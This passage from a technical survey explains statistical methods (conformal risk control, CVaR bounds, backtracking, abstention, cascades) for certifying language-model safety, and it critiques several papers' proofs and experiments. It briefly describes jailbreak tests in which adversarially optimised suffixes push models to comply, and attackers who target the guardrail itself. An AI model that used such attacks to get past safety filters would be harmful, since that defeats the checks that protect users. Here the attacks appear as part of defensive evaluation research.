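3. Take the highest human rating among the kept candidates as the prompt's loss. If no candidate remains, the system refuses and the loss is 0.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on CVaR (or VaR) of these losses at each cut-off.
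5. Choose the largest t for which the bound is at most α both there and at every lower cut-off.

A lower cut-off can only remove candidates, so it never raises the highest rating among those kept for a prompt. The loss is therefore monotone, even if the machine score is poorly related to the human ratings. Because the loss uses the highest rating, the guarantee covers whichever kept candidate the system sends, so the operator can choose the most informative one, for example. However, the limit may be stricter than necessary for the reply that customers see.

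#### The confidence bound

The main version of the method estimates CVaR with an L-statistic, a weighted sum of the sorted losses. For CVaR at 0.9, the top tenth of the losses have equal weight and the rest have none. In large samples this estimate is approximately normal, so the bound is the estimate plus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple is 1.645 for δ = 0.05.

The standard error of the CVaR estimate is the standard deviation of the losses, with every loss below VaR raised to VaR, divided by (1 − β)√n. If 1,000 losses had the same proportions as the 100 scores above, it would be about 0.042 for CVaR at 0.9, compared with 0.004 for the mean. The CVaR estimate would be 0.34, with an upper bound of about 0.41.

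This guarantee is asymptotic, so it bounds the failure probability by δ only in the limit of large samples. The approximation may be poor when the worst harms are rare. Suppose one prompt in 500 leads to a loss of 1 and all other losses are close to 0. CVaR at 0.99 is then about 0.2. But 13.5% of calibration sets with 1,000 prompts contain no such case, and for those the estimate and its standard error are both close to 0. With a limit of 0.1, the method would fail on all of these sets, so its failure probability would be at least 13.5%, well above the intended 5%.

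Chen and colleagues also give two versions that are valid in finite samples. Both bound all quantiles at once, as Prompt Risk Control does. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality to bound the quantile at each level p by the observed quantile at p + ε, where ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 6,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.0175, so the top 1.75% of quantiles have no observed counterpart and must be set to the largest possible loss. If that loss is 1, this adds 0.175 to the bound on CVaR at 0.9, even if every observed loss is 0.

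The other version uses the Berk–Jones statistic, which gives tighter bounds near the extremes. Both versions are more conservative than the L-statistic because they hold for every weighting of the quantiles, while the operator needs a bound for only one. For rare, severe harms, the finite-sample versions seem safer. Alternatively, the operator can limit the mean excess over a fixed c, as described above.

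#### Results and costs

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to measure toxic completions. They sampled 40 replies to each prompt from Llama 2 7B, removed low-quality and near-duplicate ones, and kept at most 32 per prompt. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing.

The original Detoxify classifier rated these replies in place of human annotators, and a version retrained on a biased sample of comments supplied the machine score. Chen and colleagues varied the sample to produce three machine scores, whose rank correlations with the "human" score were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. This made it easy to vary how much the two scores disagreed, but two versions of one classifier may disagree in simpler ways than a classifier and a person do.

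All three versions kept CVaR on the test prompts within the limit, for limits from 0.15 to 0.35 and β at 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. The L-statistic version came closest to the limit and needed the fewest draws, and its advantage grew with β. Its VaR results were extremely close to the limit.

Chen and colleagues suggest sampling replies until one scores below the cut-off, so the number of draws matters. If a draw passes with probability p(x) for prompt x, the expected number of draws is the average of 1/p(x) over prompts. A few difficult prompts can dominate this average. If 95% of prompts have a pass probability of one half and the other 5% have one of 1%, the average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9 draws, and the difficult prompts account for 5 of these. Fewer draws were needed as the machine score's correlation with the "human" score rose. A poor scoring model therefore increases the number of draws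 without invalidating the guarantee.

In calibration, a prompt whose candidates all fail has a loss of 0 because the system refuses. If the deployed system instead keeps sampling on such a prompt until a reply passes, it will eventually send a reply whose harm was not included in the calibration loss. The deployed system should therefore stop after the same number of draws as in calibration, apply the same quality checks and refuse if nothing has passed.

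Counting a refusal as zero harm is reasonable when measuring toxicity, because a refusal offends no one. It is less reasonable when a user asks what to do about an overdose, because withholding an answer could harm them.

A later test suggests that the filter can be much too strict. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the L-statistic method to calibrate a fixed cut-off on 1,000 samples, with a limit of 0.1 on CVaR at 0.85. The method chose a very low cut-off, and CVaR stayed well below the limit, even when the distribution of replies did not change over time. They call the resulting system severely over-conservative and propose adjusting the cut-off during deployment instead.

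### Backtracking while the model writes

The filters described so far act on complete replies. If a long reply becomes unsafe in its last sentence, the system discards the whole text and starts again. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks the reply as the model writes it and discards only the part that causes the problem.

The system divides the text into claims, which in practice are segments that end at a full stop or a line break. It recognises a boundary when the language model assigns a high enough probability to such a mark and the current segment has reached a minimum length. At each boundary, a guardrail model (a classifier for unsafe content) scores the text so far. The system subtracts the highest score for any unsafe category from the score for "safe". If the result is at or below a threshold, it backtracks by deleting the latest claim and sampling a new one. Raising the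 threshold leads to more backtracking.

Sometimes the model keeps producing unsafe continuations from the same point. After a set number of wasted steps, the system perturbs the model's stored internal state, for instance by adding random noise, so the next attempt is more likely to differ. The system also keeps the computations for claims that have passed, which saves time after each deletion.

#### What the bound covers

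To certify this whole procedure, Kang and colleagues treat it as a black box. The risk of a reply is 1 minus the guardrail model's probability that the reply is safe. They measure the average risk on a calibration set and add a margin to obtain an upper bound r̂. They prove in their first theorem that the risk of a new reply is at most r̂ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof uses the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities, which describe how far a sample mean is likely to fall below the true mean. It shows that the mean risk over prompts is at most r̂, except with probability δ over the draw of the calibration set. The theorem's wording instead suggests a limit on the risk of each reply, a much stronger claim that is false in general. Suppose 10% of replies have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. With a large calibration set, r̂ is only slightly above 0.1, so 10% of replies exceed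 it. With δ = 0.05, the theorem as worded would allow at most 5% to do so.

A second theorem covers choosing among several configurations, such as different backtracking thresholds. It divides δ among them, as Learn Then Test does with Bonferroni's correction. This theorem also bounds only the mean.

Kang and colleagues also claim that the backtracking system produces safe replies with the same relative frequencies as the original model, assuming that an unsafe beginning makes the whole reply unsafe and that the perturbation step is left out. This isn't true in general either. Suppose the model opens with sentence A or sentence B, each half the time. Both openings are safe, but half of the continuations after A are unsafe and none after B are. One third of the original model's safe replies begin with A. The backtracking system replaces only the unsafe continuation and keeps the opening, so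 half of its replies begin with A. The risk bound doesn't depend on this claim, because it uses the measured risks.

#### Results

The experiments tested two Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests from the AdvBench and JailbreakBench benchmarks. To make the test harder, Kang and colleagues added to each request a string of text that an automated attack had optimised to make the model comply. They compared backtracking with ordinary generation and four other defences, including safety reminders in the prompt and a method that generates ten replies and returns the safest.

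Backtracking had the lowest average risk and the lowest bound in every comparison, and the bounds were close to the observed averages. Every configuration that Kang and colleagues certified for a risk limit of 0.10 stayed below that limit on test data. Higher backtracking thresholds gave lower and less variable risk. Backtracking was also faster than choosing from ten replies, taking about 7 seconds per request instead of more than 40. Storing earlier computations reduced backtracking's time to less than 5 seconds.

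The comparison is biased towards backtracking, however, because the guardrail model that triggers it also defines the risk, so any unsafe reply it misses counts as safe. Ratings from people, or at least from an unrelated scoring model, would be a better test. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, so with one reply to each and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the risk would be about 3% even if no reply were unsafe.

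The bound also applies only to requests like those in the calibration set. Kang and colleagues optimised the attacks against the language models. An attacker who optimised against the complete system, including its guardrail model, could produce a different distribution of requests. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new attack strategies may invalidate the certificate.

### Counting draws until an unsafe reply

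A user who dislikes a reply can often ask for another, and a persistent user can do so thousands of times, so a guarantee about a single reply isn't enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition matters. They gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests and used a scoring model to judge the replies. The table compares one greedy reply, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

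| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the scoring model could inflate the last column. With 10,000 draws, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 63% of requests at least once. The actual rate is probably much lower, since at most 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B can be false alarms. If the rate is similar for the other models, false alarms explain only a small part of the figures for the Llama models and Qwen.

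Drawing this many replies for each prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues get similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer draws by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares such methods on toxic stories with a budget of 14,336 draws, and uses 1,048,576 direct draws for a reference value. These methods estimate the probability of harm for a given prompt but don't provide a conformal guarantee.

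#### A lower bound for each prompt

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, provide a guarantee on how many replies can be drawn before one is unsafe. For each prompt x, they define T as the number of the draw that gives the first unsafe reply. They aim to predict a number L(x) from the prompt alone such that T is at least L(x) for 90% of new prompts. When that holds, the first L(x) − 1 draws are all safe.

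If the draws are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the chance that T is at least L equals (1 − p)^(L−1). For p = 0.001, the largest L that keeps this chance at or above 90% is 106. The guarantee also applies when each reply depends on earlier ones, for example when an attacker revises the request after every refusal, provided that calibration uses the same process.

T is often unknown. If the operator draws ten replies to a prompt and all are safe, T is at least 11 but could be much larger. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The same thing happens when a patient leaves a medical trial before the event of interest. Discarding the censored prompts would remove mostly the safest ones, and setting T to 11 would make the censored prompts look far more dangerous than they are.

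Davidov and colleagues train a model to predict quantiles of T from the text of the prompt. For instance, its 10% quantile for a prompt might be 200 draws. These predictions may be wrong, so the method uses a separate calibration set to choose a quantile level τ. For each τ, it estimates how often an unsafe reply appears before the predicted number of draws. It then picks the largest τ such that this estimate is at most 10% at τ and at every lower level.

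A calibration prompt can contribute to the estimate only if its budget is at least as large as the prediction. Such prompts are not representative, because a small budget is more likely to be enough for a dangerous prompt. The method corrects for this by weighting, so a prompt that had a one-in-four chance of receiving a sufficient budget, and did receive it, counts four times. The operator knows these chances exactly because it assigns the budgets. The budget may depend on the prompt but not on the replies, so the operator cannot extend a prompt's budget after seeing suspicious early replies.

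#### Spending a limited budget

A simple design gives every prompt a random budget from the same distribution. Few prompts with large predictions then receive enough draws, and the very large weights on those few make the estimate unstable.

The better design gives each prompt either as many draws as its prediction requires, up to a cap, or none at all. Fewer draws would contribute nothing to the estimate, and any more would be wasted. Davidov and colleagues choose each prompt's probability of being tested to minimise the average weight within the total budget. If no probability reaches 1, each is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of draws the prompt requires. A prompt that requires 100 times as many draws as another is therefore a tenth as likely to be tested.

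The theorem holds in finite samples for any language model, however accurate the predictions are, but it guarantees somewhat less than 90% because it subtracts a term that grows with the largest possible weight. With 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05, this term is about 3 percentage points if every weight is 1, and 14 points if weights can reach 8. A small budget leads to large weights, which weaken the guarantee.

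#### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

In an experiment by Davidov and colleagues, actual coverage was much closer to the target than the theorem requires. They generated about 30 million replies to 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which was feasible because the model they used, Llama 3.2 1B, is small. A reply counted as unsafe if its Detoxify score was above 0.5. They trained the prediction model on half the prompts, with 500 replies to each, and used a fifth of the prompts for calibration and another fifth for testing.

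The optimised design achieved close to 90% coverage at every budget tested, with little variation over five runs. Its bounds also became larger, and so more informative, as the budget grew. With the simple design, coverage fell below the target at small budgets and varied widely. The uncalibrated predictions covered more than 90% of prompts, so their bounds were lower than necessary. In a simulation with mostly dangerous prompts, however, they covered less than 90%, so an operator cannot assume that a prediction model's errors will be conservative.

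After calibration, the method calls the prediction model once for each new prompt and needs no draws from the language model. An operator could use L(x) to limit how many times a user may regenerate a reply. If users are allowed L(x) − 1 draws for each prompt, at most about 10% of prompts will lead to an unsafe reply within those draws.

Davidov and colleagues also suggest using a low bound as a signal that a prompt needs stronger checks. This is a reasonable way to rank prompts, but the 90% guarantee does not carry over to the prompts that remain. For example, if coverage is 97.5% for four fifths of prompts and 60% for the fifth with the highest bounds, overall coverage is still 90%. But an operator who relaxes the checks on that last fifth will see unsafe replies arrive before the bound on 40% of them. Davidov and colleagues warn against this use and leave guarantees for selected groups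 to future work.

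## Refusing to answer or passing the prompt to another model

A guarantee that holds on average over all prompts can fail on the subset that a system selects to answer. A system that can abstain computes a confidence score for each prompt, answers if the score is at least λ, and otherwise refuses or passes the prompt to a person or another model. The score might be, for example, the average probability of the answer's tokens or the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer.

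### Risk among answered prompts

Suppose a system receives 100 prompts and answers ten, two of them wrongly. The risk is 2% over all prompts but 20% among answered prompts, and someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the second figure.

Conformal risk control directly limits the risk over all prompts. The loss is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains, so a stricter threshold never raises it. (Scoring a refusal as harmless has the problem already described for the overdose question.) *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that the standard theorem doesn't apply directly to the risk among answered prompts. This risk is a ratio and can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. If the system answered 40 of the 100 prompts under a more lenient threshold and made the same two errors, the risk among answered prompts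 would be 5%. The stricter threshold withholds 30 of the correct answers, which leaves two errors in 10 answers and raises the risk to 20%.

Learn Then Test can handle this because it doesn't need monotonicity. For any threshold fixed in advance, the calibration prompts that pass it are a random sample of the prompts the system would answer. An upper confidence bound on their mean loss is therefore valid for the risk among answered prompts. The operator can test thresholds from the strictest down, as Jung and colleagues did for a scoring model's verdicts. However, each bound uses only the calibration prompts that pass its threshold, so if only a tenth of 999 pass, the bound depends on about 100 of them.

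### The minimum abstention rate

If a model is wrong too often, no choice of threshold can meet the limit without many refusals. Let μ be the base risk, the mean loss if the system answered every prompt. Let M be the largest possible loss, and let p be the share of prompts that the system answers. The base risk has two parts:

- Answered prompts contribute at most αp, if the system meets the limit α among them.
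- Withheld prompts would have contributed at most M(1 − p), because no loss exceeds M.

So μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), which rearranges to

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α).

The right side is the minimum abstention rate when μ is above α. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proposes computing this minimum before any calibration. In one of Kotte's tests, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a base risk of 0.24 when it listed the names in news articles. With α = 0.10 and M = 1, the system must abstain on at least 15.6% of prompts (0.14/0.90). For the 3-billion-parameter version, which had a base risk of 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%.

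The system reaches the minimum abstention rate only if its score picks out the worst outputs perfectly. Suppose the loss is always 0 or 1 and a model gets 240 of 1,000 prompts wrong. If the system withholds 156 answers and all of them are wrong, 84 errors remain among 844 answers, just under 10%. If only half of the withheld answers are wrong, the system has to withhold 350 to reach 10%, leaving 65 errors among 650 answers. In general, the required abstention rate is (μ − α)/(q − α), where q is the mean loss of the withheld outputs. If the score is unrelated to the loss, q = μ and the system must refuse everything.

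A 10% limit over all prompts is easier to meet, especially when the score is poor. With a perfect score, the system must withhold 140 wrong answers instead of the 156 above. If the score is useless, withholding about 58% of answers at random still meets the limit, because it removes about 58% of the errors.

Graded losses can also raise the required abstention rate above the formula's minimum, because too few outputs may have the largest loss. In Kotte's example, the loss is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and α = 0.25. The formula gives a minimum of one third, but even a perfect score requires abstaining on half of the prompts.

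### Certifying structured output

Kotte tested how often calibration succeeds in practice, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets covering entity lists, short answers, multiple-choice labels and JSON. Combining these with up to six confidence scores and four risk limits (5%, 10%, 15% and 20%) gave 716 configurations. For each one, the procedure used 60% of the data for calibration and looked for a threshold that kept the risk among answered prompts within the limit, with δ = 0.1.

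Kotte compared three confidence bounds. Hoeffding's depends only on the number of answered prompts, while the empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of their losses. The third is a betting test, in which an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before seeing each loss, bets that it will be below α. If the true risk is α or more, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so the chance of ever holding 1/δ units is at most δ. When δ is 0.1, reaching ten units is therefore good evidence that the risk is below α.

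The table shows how many configurations each bound certified. The base risks are averages over five of the models, and the ranges cover the datasets for each task.

| Task | Loss | Base risk | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity lists | 1 − F1 over entities | 36–54% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Short answers | 1 unless the answer matches exactly | 44–80% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
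| Labels | 1 if the label is wrong | 33–52% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| JSON | 1 − F1 over fields | 3% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | | | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

F1 combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed. All four losses compare the output's content with a reference answer, so they measure accuracy rather than form alone. The JSON loss compares pairs of field names and values, so a valid object with wrong values scores badly. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often models produce valid JSON.

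JSON was easy because the models already made few errors. Their average base risk on these tasks was below every limit tested, so the minimum abstention rate was usually zero. Kotte cautions that the JSON tasks came from templates, and that this regularity may have made the tasks easier. On the other tasks, the base risk was far above most of the limits, and no combination of model, dataset and score was certified at 5% or 10%. At a limit of 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the combinations for entity lists, 13% for short answers and 19% for labels.

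Kotte attributes the failures mainly to the high base risks. But a high base risk only forces the system to abstain, and in the example with a minimum of 15.6%, the system could in principle still have answered most prompts. Weak scores were another obstacle. On the news articles, a score based on token probabilities ranked a good output above a bad one only about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A score based on agreement among ten samples did so 71% of the time, but Kotte did not compute it for the largest model.

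The order of testing may also have caused some failures. The scan starts at the strictest threshold that at least 20 calibration prompts pass and stops at the first failure. With a limit of 10%, even if no answer contains an error, Hoeffding's bound needs at least 150 answers, the Bernstein bound 71 and the betting test 49. If only 20 prompts pass the first threshold, all three bounds fail there at every limit in the table, however good the answers are, and the procedure never reaches the more lenient thresholds, where the sample might be large enough. An operator could avoid this by starting at a threshold that a few hundred prompts pass, as long as the choice depends only on the scores, not the losses.

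An exact binomial test gives a sharper bound for losses of 0 or 1, so it needs only 22 error-free answers at the same limit. Kotte reports that the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also needs 22, certified 94 configurations.

On the main split of the data, no certified configuration exceeded its risk limit on the test prompts, and over five splits only one did. But when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the risk exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Kotte reports that certified configurations abstained on only 7.5% of prompts on average, against about 85% for thresholds tuned without a guarantee. This comparison is misleading, because the first figure covers only certified configurations, most of them for JSON, while the second includes the hard tasks.

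### Selecting trustworthy outputs from a batch

Some operators have a batch of outputs and want to know which ones they can use without review. A hospital with drafts of 100 X-ray reports, for example, might want to send the reliable ones to doctors and the rest to a radiologist. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) proposes a way to select outputs so that most of those selected are "aligned", meaning that they meet whatever criterion has been chosen.

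The method controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected outputs that fail the criterion, where a batch with no selections counts as 0. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on reference cases to predict whether an output meets the criterion.
2. Use this model to score a separate calibration set of n outputs, whose true status is known, and the m new outputs.
3. For each new output, count the calibration outputs that fail the criterion and score at least as high. Add 1 and divide by n + 1. The result is its conformal p-value, which is small if few failing outputs score so well.
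4. Sort the p-values and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. Select the outputs with the k smallest p-values.

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control the FDR. Suppose n = 999, m = 100 and α = 0.05, and 14 failing calibration outputs score at least as high as the 30th-best new output. That new output's p-value is (14 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.015, which equals 0.05 × 30/100, so the method selects at least the 30 best outputs. Based on the calibration set, about 1.5 of every 100 new outputs should both fail and score this high, which is 5% of 30.

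The guarantee holds in finite samples if the calibration outputs and the new ones are exchangeable. A poor prediction model only leads to fewer selections.

#### How the FDR differs from the risk among answered prompts

The FDR is the share of selected outputs that fail, averaged over batches, so its meaning depends on batch size. In a batch of one, it is the chance that the method selects the output and the output fails. This is the risk over all prompts, which was 2% in the opening example, where the risk among answered prompts was 20%. When the batch is large and the method selects many outputs, the FDR is usually close to the risk among answered prompts. A chatbot that answers prompts one at a time therefore gets a much weaker guarantee from this method than a hospital that processes its reports in bulk.

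Gui and colleagues prefer the FDR partly because it can be controlled even when no output meets the criterion. In that case, every selection is wrong, so the risk among selected outputs is 100% whenever the method selects anything, but the method can still keep the FDR at 5% by selecting nothing in 95% of batches. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats guarantees about sets of outputs, individually accepted answers and selected batches as addressing different questions, and does not rank them by strength.

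#### Results on questions and X-ray reports

Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two older models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. They counted an answer as acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The average FDR over 500 runs stayed within the limit for both models. At a limit of 5%, the method selected about half of LLaMA's acceptable answers but almost none of OPT's. About half of OPT's answers were unacceptable, compared with at most a quarter of LLaMA's.

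They also asked each model for the probability that its own answer was correct and selected answers with a probability of at least 1 − α. This exceeded the limit because the models were overconfident. It also found fewer acceptable answers, which suggests these probabilities were less informative than the trained model's predictions. Measures of agreement among 20 sampled answers were generally better at predicting which answers were acceptable.

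For chest X-rays, the method again kept the FDR within the limit, though it selected a smaller share of the acceptable reports. About 500 reference cases, including those used to train the prediction model, were enough in both applications.

The criterion for X-ray reports was rather lenient. A program called CheXbert converted each report into 14 yes-or-no labels, and a report was acceptable if no more than two differed from the labels for a radiologist's report. Gui and colleagues note that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluation and suggest using human labels. For medical use, I would treat a low FDR under this criterion only as a first filter.

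### Handing the choice to a more cautious model

Refusing is often wasteful, because another model or a person might be able to handle the prompt. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calibrates when a Primary model should hand a decision to a more cautious Guardian. The Primary might be optimized for helpfulness or low cost, and the Guardian can be a model or a human. Both score every option on a finite list, such as several candidate replies.

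The system first forms a relaxed candidate set, which contains every option whose Primary score is within λ of the highest. If the set contains only one option, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses from the set. The Primary therefore decides alone when the score gap, the difference between its two highest scores, is larger than λ.

The loss is the Guardian's highest score for any option on the full list, minus its highest score for any option in the candidate set. For example, suppose a prompt has three candidate replies:

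| Reply | Primary's score | Guardian's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With λ = 0.1, the set contains only A, and the loss is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. With λ = 0.3, the Guardian can choose B, which reduces the loss to 0.4, and with λ = 0.8 it can choose C, which reduces it to 0. Increasing λ only adds options, so the loss never rises, and conformal risk control can pick the smallest λ that keeps the expected loss at or below α.

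#### The PKU-SafeRLHF experiment

Overman and Bayati tested the trade-off between helpfulness and safety on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 90,000 prompts with two replies each. Human annotators marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and rated the severity of any safety violation from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept the 3,552 prompts where the severities differed and the more helpful reply was not the safer one.

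GPT-4.1 was the Primary and scored helpfulness, with instructions to ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that selected the less severe reply based on human severity labels. Each of 30 trials used 500 prompts for calibration and another 500 for testing. The table shows the average results for three of the six limits.

| System | Chose the more helpful reply | Mean excess severity | Guardian decided |
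|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| α = 0.50 | 44.3% | 0.482 | 35.6% |
| α = 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| α = 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

Excess severity is the severity of the chosen reply minus that of the less severe reply. Its mean stayed below the limit in all six cases. The paper defines the Guardian's score as 0 or 1 but reports excess severity on the severity scale, where it can reach 3. On that scale, the correction term in calibration should be 3/501 instead of 1/501, which makes little difference here.

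Conformal Arbitrage did only modestly better than a much simpler method, which lets the Guardian decide on a random share of prompts, with the share set to give the same mean severity. Its largest advantage at any limit was at α = 0.30, where it chose the more helpful reply 3.7 percentage points more often. The Guardian also relied on human labels that already existed. In a real deployment with a human Guardian, people would have to compare the replies to about 72% of such prompts, although these were deliberately difficult cases.

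Overman and Bayati also give a proof that their rule is nearly as useful as the best rule based on the score gap, with a difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. However, the proof treats a bound that holds on average over calibration sets as if it held for each set. The chosen λ typically varies by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the difference may shrink more slowly than they claim. This error does not affect the limit on the loss.

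#### What the limit covers

The method requires a finite list of options, so it cannot directly control a model that writes free text. An operator can sample several replies and use them as the list, but the guarantee then covers only the choice among those replies.

It also limits how far the chosen reply falls short of the Guardian's best choice, which may itself be harmful. If the two replies to a prompt have severities of 2 and 3, choosing the first gives a loss of 0 even though that reply is a serious violation. So the mean excess severity of 0.08 in the experiment does not mean the chosen replies were nearly harmless.

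One remedy is to add a fixed refusal to every list and have the Guardian give it the highest possible score. The loss then measures how far the chosen reply scores below a harmless one. This would probably require a larger λ, because a Primary that scores helpfulness will usually rank the refusal last.

### Risk in a chain of models

A cascade extends the handover to several models, usually from cheapest to most expensive. Each model answers if its confidence reaches its own threshold and otherwise passes the prompt on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use the fact that a cascade accepts at most one model's answer per prompt, so the risk over all prompts is the sum of the models' contributions.

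Suppose 1,000 prompts enter a cascade of three models. The first answers 600 with 30 errors, the second answers 300 with 30 errors, and the third answers 100 with 20 errors. These errors are 3%, 3% and 2% of all prompts, so the total risk is 8%. The models' error rates on the prompts they answer are 5%, 10% and 20%, which cannot be added to get the total risk. The third model has the highest error rate but contributes least to the total because it answers the fewest prompts.

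An operator can therefore divide a total limit α into a share α_k for each model. Sun and colleagues fix the shares and thresholds first, then run the whole cascade on a separate certification set for each model. Model k passes if (m_k + 1)/(n_k + 1) ≤ α_k, where m_k is the number of wrong answers it accepts on its set of n_k prompts. They deploy the cascade only if every model passes, and otherwise use a fallback policy chosen in advance.

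They prove that the expected risk of this procedure is at most α, even if errors by different models are correlated. But this average counts the loss as 0 when certification fails. For example, if α is 10% and a cascade with a true risk of 15% passes one time in twenty, it contributes only 0.75% to the average. An operator who sees it pass would still deploy a cascade that exceeds the limit. A confidence bound with a small δ would protect better against this.

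The fallback can also return a wrong answer. When no model in a deployed cascade is confident enough, the system sends the answer with the highest confidence, which can be wrong too. The certified risk includes neither kind of answer. This made little difference in the tests, where the deployed cascades used such an answer for only 3 of 900 questions, but it could matter more with stricter thresholds.

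Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the cascade with its middle model, GLM-4-9B, used alone. The cascade's accuracy and cost are for a limit of 45%, and costs are relative to a simple routing system.

| Benchmark | Lowest limit certified | Cascade: accuracy | Cascade: cost | Middle model: accuracy | Middle model: cost |
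|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 35% | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 30% | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 40% | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The middle model was cheaper and more accurate than this cascade on every benchmark, so there was no reason to use the cascade. The certified limits are also too high for most purposes.

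Dividing the limit among the models also makes certification harder. On GSM8K with a limit of 25%, the three models' statistics added up to 18.2%, but certification failed because the third model's statistic, 3.12%, exceeded its share of 3.07%. The separate checks show which model to improve or which share to enlarge. An operator who only needs to limit the total risk can instead count the wrong answers accepted anywhere in the cascade and make a single check using all the certification data together.

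## Changing which responses the model is likely to give

A filter only accepts or rejects what the model has already written, but an operator can also change how likely the model is to write each reply. Suppose the company with the legal-advice rule trains a new version of its chatbot, which is more helpful but may break the rule more often. The company knows how often the old version breaks the rule. A blend of the two might be more helpful than the old version and still stay within the 5% limit, and the company could use calibration to determine how much weight the blend can give the new version.

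The labelled replies come from the old version, so they are not exchangeable with replies from the blend. But the operator causes this shift and can calculate it, because a language model assigns a probability to every text it can produce. The operator can work out how much more or less likely the blend is to give each labelled reply than the old version was, and weight the reply accordingly, although choosing the blend is harder than calculating these weights.

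### Why the standard rule can fail

Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter, and a blend may not meet this requirement. Legal advice breaks the rule at every setting, and the setting only changes how often the chatbot gives it. A stricter setting can make one violation rarer and another more common, so the average loss can rise.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes calibration fail. In the version below, each entry is the chance that the chatbot breaks the rule on a prompt, and the limit is two thirds.

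| Prompt | Setting 1 (most lenient) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the prompts form the calibration set and the third is new. The standard rule assumes a loss of 1 for the new prompt and picks the most lenient setting at which the three losses average at most two thirds, so the two calibration losses can add up to at most 1. If A is new, the losses of B and C at setting 1 add up to 1, so the rule picks setting 1, where A's loss is 1. If B is new, the rule picks setting 2, and if C is new, it picks setting 3. The new prompt's loss is 1 in every case.

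### Capping the departure from a safe model

Prinster and colleagues propose a method called conformal policy control, where a policy is the probability distribution over replies to each prompt. It has five steps:

1. Take a safe model whose risk is at most α, and an improved model whose risk is unknown.
2. For a reply a to a prompt x, compute the likelihood ratio p_new(a|x)/p_safe(a|x), which is how many times more probable the reply is under the improved model.
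3. For a cap β, define a blend that gives each reply a probability proportional to the smaller of p_new(a|x) and β·p_safe(a|x).
4. Estimate the blend's risk from labelled replies by the safe model, starting with the smallest cap. Raise β until the estimate exceeds α, and use the last value before that.
5. After deployment, draw a reply from the improved model and keep it with probability β divided by its likelihood ratio, or always if the ratio is below β. If the reply fails, draw again. This is rejection sampling.

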